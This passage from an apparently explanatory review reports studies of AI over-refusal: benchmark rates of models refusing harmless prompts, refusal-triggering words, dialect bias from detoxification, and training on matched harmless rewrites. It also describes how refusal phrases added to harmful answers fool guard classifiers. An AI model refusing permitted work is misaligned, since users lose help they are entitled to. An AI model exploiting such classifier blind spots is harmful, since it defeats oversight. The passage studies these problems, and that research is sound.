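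Later benchmarks are larger or harder. OR-Bench contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts that seem unsafe but aren't, and its hard subset contains those that strong models tended to refuse. PHTest and FalseReject also consist mainly of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a set of 580 safe and unsafe prompts, with the words most likely to cause a refusal marked, and a second set of multi-turn conversations.

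In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on many of these benchmarks. The table shows how often each model wrote a refusal, counting only answers that two judge models from other companies both classed as refusals:

| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | PHTest, harmless prompts | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful prompts) |
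|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 2.3% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 2.8% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to tell these models apart, since none of them refused more than seven of its 250 safe prompts. A model that refused every prompt containing "kill" would do far worse, so refusals triggered by a single word have largely disappeared. The harder sets still produce many refusals, but individual words may not be the cause. Haiku 4.5 refused more harmless prompts than any other model, and more harmful ones too, so it may be more cautious in general.

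The low refusal figures for Opus 5 on harmful prompts are misleading, because a separate classifier blocked another 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts. The classifier also blocked 17.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, nearly three times as many as the model refused. Users see both as refusals, but only the model's own refusals are evidence of what it learned.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how researchers count refusals. Many studies search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Over all of Jordan's prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges' rate was 20.9%, because the model often begins with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the method gave 7.0%, while the judges' rate was 11.5%.

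In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between easy and hard benchmarks. Their scores measure how often a model responds appropriately. On XSTest, the 20 leading models they tested scored between 81 and 94, apparently because the researchers counted the unsafe prompts as well as the safe ones. On OR-Bench, the scores ranged from 15 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B to 98 for Grok 3. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude improved from 20 to 81 between versions 3.5 and 4.5, while OpenAI's score fell from 93 for GPT-4o to 66 for GPT-5.

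A low refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't prove good judgment. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of prompts about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time on benign prompts, while Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% of the time on all prompts, including borderline ones. Neither rate suggests that the model was distinguishing carefully between requests. Claude's high rate could come from a general policy on biology, in which case the model was reacting to the topic rather than to alarming words.

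### Scoring single words

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied which words push a model towards refusing, using eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They appended a harmful word, such as "bomb", or a neutral word of about the same length, such as "garden", to the same prompt and compared the model's activations just before it began its answer. They averaged the differences over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words to get a direction in the residual stream. Adding this direction to the activations made all eight models refuse more often, and subtracting it made them refuse less often, so the direction causally affects refusals.

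The researchers then scored words by how far each one moved the activations along the direction. Among the 71,583 words scored for Qwen3.5-4B, sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked near the top. The scores also predicted refusals on new prompts. Appending words from the lowest-scoring 1% lowered the refusal rate by 16.5 percentage points, while appending words from the highest-scoring 1% raised it by 36.7 points.

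However, an appended word can change what the user seems to want. When the researchers added high-scoring words to harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of the refusals. A model that reads an added crime term this way may be responding to the apparent intent.

Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test because it makes the wording plainer without changing the request. In harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, replacing the highest-scoring word lowered the refusal rate by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model, while replacing a word that scored near zero lowered it by only 1 to 5 points. In harmful prompts, replacing the word that named the harm lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 points. Wording therefore affects refusals in both columns of the table, including some refusals of harmful requests.

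This test worked for only 64% of the harmful prompts. For about a quarter, no synonym kept the meaning without also sounding harmful, as with words like "bomb". Wording and intent can't be fully separated in such requests, so it is also hard to write plainly worded versions of them for the bottom row of the table.

A word's score depends on the prompts it is added to. For Qwen3.5-4B, "bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile of scored words when the researchers added it to prompts the model tended to refuse, but at the 70th when they added it to prompts the model normally answered. Scores also differ between models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. Zhang and colleagues note that their experiments don't show that safety training created this sensitivity. They suggest scoring the words at several stages of training to see when it appears.

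### Refusal phrases in guard models

Wording can also make a model too trusting. A guard model is a classifier that checks a chatbot's answers, and sometimes users' requests, for harmful content. An answer can refuse or comply and be harmful or harmless, which gives another table of four cells. The easiest cell to overlook contains answers that refuse and then give dangerous advice anyway.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guard models. They found that 10,651 of its 21,286 answers to harmful requests are refusals, all labeled harmless. In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. Refusals labeled harmful are rare because developers usually get harmless answers from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without it.

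When nearly all the training answers that contain refusal phrases are safe, a guard model can learn to treat those phrases as proof of safety. Feng and colleagues tested for this by adding refusal phrases to harmful answers without changing the rest. The guard trained on WildGuardMix then changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for more than a third of the harmful answers in one test set, while adding unrelated sentences had almost no effect. Guards trained on GR-Train were also affected, but less. Two guards whose training data included a wider variety of safe answers, such as explanations of the danger or offers of other help, changed their verdicts only about one time in twenty, hardly more often than with unrelated sentences.

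The guards also differ in their base models and training methods, so the comparison can't prove that the missing cell caused the weakness. But the pattern is consistent with that explanation, and theory predicts this mechanism when two features always occur together. Switching off a small part of each guard's network reduced the failures by about four fifths, and the guards still recognized genuine refusals nearly as well as before.

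The shortcut matters for preference training because developers use guard models to select and label pairs. If a guard passes harmful answers that contain a refusal, those answers can become the chosen half of a pair. Preference training would then reward the harmful content along with the refusal phrase.

### Dialect and identity terms

Dialect and mentions of minorities, like alarming words, can be mistaken for signs of harm. Two studies from 2021 found that reducing toxicity can make a model worse at handling dialects and text about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless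 tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority.

The gap between dialects also grew with the strength of detoxification. Before detoxification, GPT-2 was about three times worse at predicting harmless tweets in African American English than their equivalents in White-aligned English. Under an extreme setting of another detoxification method, it was almost 400 times worse. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models' continuations strayed further from the topic when the prompt was in African American English.

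Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments behind these methods. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups often appear in text labelled toxic. Annotators who don't know African American English also tend to misjudge it as toxic. A model or classifier trained on such labels learns to avoid both the group names and African American English.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar side effects in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Combining methods reduced the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, as scored by Perspective, from 87% to 8%. But the methods made the model worse at text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, people also often disagreed with the remaining high toxicity scores, so reducing the scores further may mostly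 have removed harmless text.

Neither study trained on pairs of toxic text and its rewrite. Such pairs should reduce the problem for group names that appear in both halves, but they could make it worse for dialect, because the rewrites in ParaDetox tend to be closer to standard English than the originals. Preference training on these pairs could therefore make a model avoid dialect along with insults, though neither study tested this.

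*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) measured how often Google's Gemma 3 gave evasive answers. It did so for 28.6% of prompts when the user's profile stated that they were Black and 20.0% when it stated that they were White. When African American English was the only sign of the user's background, the rate was 5.3%, close to the 4.3% for the White comparison group without a stated race. Naming a race had a much larger effect than dialect. The whole dataset contained only 38 outright refusals, so a search for those alone would have missed nearly all of the evasive answers.

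*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found only a small effect of dialect on refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts with tweets in African American English and 39% of those with standard English versions. Two other models, including DeepSeek-V3, almost never refused prompts of either kind. These results are compatible with the 2021 studies, which measured how well models predict and continue dialect text. A model can answer speakers of African American English as readily as anyone else and still be poor at writing the dialect.

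### Training on matched requests

Most of these tests examine a finished model, so they can show that it reacts to a word or a group name, but seldom which training data caused the reaction. To find the cause, researchers must change the training data and keep everything else the same. The 2021 studies came closer to this by comparing models before and after detoxification, and a March 2026 study does it for refusals.

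In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. One of their examples asks for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. A model that learns to refuse this request may also learn to refuse requests that mention making a video or begin with "Can you help me". The researchers call such harmless wording refusal triggers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes a related explanation, in which safety training repeatedly pairs the same stock refusal with superficial features of harmful prompts.

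To extract the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and then rewrite the request, changing only what was needed to make it harmless. For instance, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from a filing cabinet. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o also wrote three more versions of each rewrite, each less similar to the original than the last.

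The researchers then trained a Llama 3 model that had no safety training to refuse the harmful requests, mixing in ordinary requests with helpful answers. Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. Afterwards it refused 71.4% of them, and 45.4% of the versions least similar to the harmful requests. Refusals spread most to the requests that most resembled the harmful training data. Activations in a related experiment with Llama 2 fit this explanation, since those for the harmless requests the model refused were closer to those for the triggers than were those for the requests it answered.

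Most people don't find a filing cabinet alarming, so these triggers don't fit neatly into the top row of the table. Safety training can turn almost any word into a cue for refusal if the word appears mainly in requests the model learns to refuse. A test built around words that people find alarming will miss such cues.

The remedy was to use the harmless rewrites, paired with helpful answers, as training data. The table compares 248 matched requests of this kind with about 22,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset:

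| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before safety training | With ordinary requests | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Not refused: harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Not refused: harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

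The matched requests prevented many more false refusals, even though there were only about a ninetieth as many of these requests. However, the model also failed to refuse slightly more harmful requests. The paper's text describes the remaining false refusals as below the original level, but its table shows them above that level in every harmless test. The comparison model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which is unusually bad, so the benefit for a commercial chatbot would probably be smaller.

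A further experiment shows that the match itself matters. When trained on the less similar versions of the rewrites instead, the model refused 55% to 60% of everyday requests, about as many as with Alpaca. All these rates come from searching for stock refusal phrases, a method that can be off by ten points or more, but the main differences are considerably larger.

Two other projects use the same principle. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs requests that name the same event or institution. One request asks for a factual explanation, and the other asks for persuasion that the model should refuse. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced refusals of harmless requests near the refusal boundary, while refusals of the requests it was meant to refuse remained high. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains a guard model on harmful requests and 155,769 harmless counterparts that keep the topic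 and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary.

A guard trained on such pairs could still learn from something other than intent, although the HaloGuard paper argues that nothing else is left to learn from. The harmless twin has to include some sign of its legitimate purpose, such as a mention of a class or a news report. The guard could learn to accept any request with such a mention, and a user with bad intentions could add one. Pairs in which the harmful request also claims a respectable purpose would make that shortcut less useful.

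Matching of this kind teaches a model that alarming or familiar words can appear in harmless requests, which corrects mistakes like refusing to discuss weeds. It helps less with harmful requests in plain words, like the one about the grandmother's signature, because the harmful halves of the pairs are still mostly requests that sound harmful. Xue and colleagues don't separate harmful requests by wording in their test results, so the extra requests that got through after matched training could be mainly plainly worded. If so, the training would have made the model less likely to refuse requests over harmless words without making it any better at recognizing harm.
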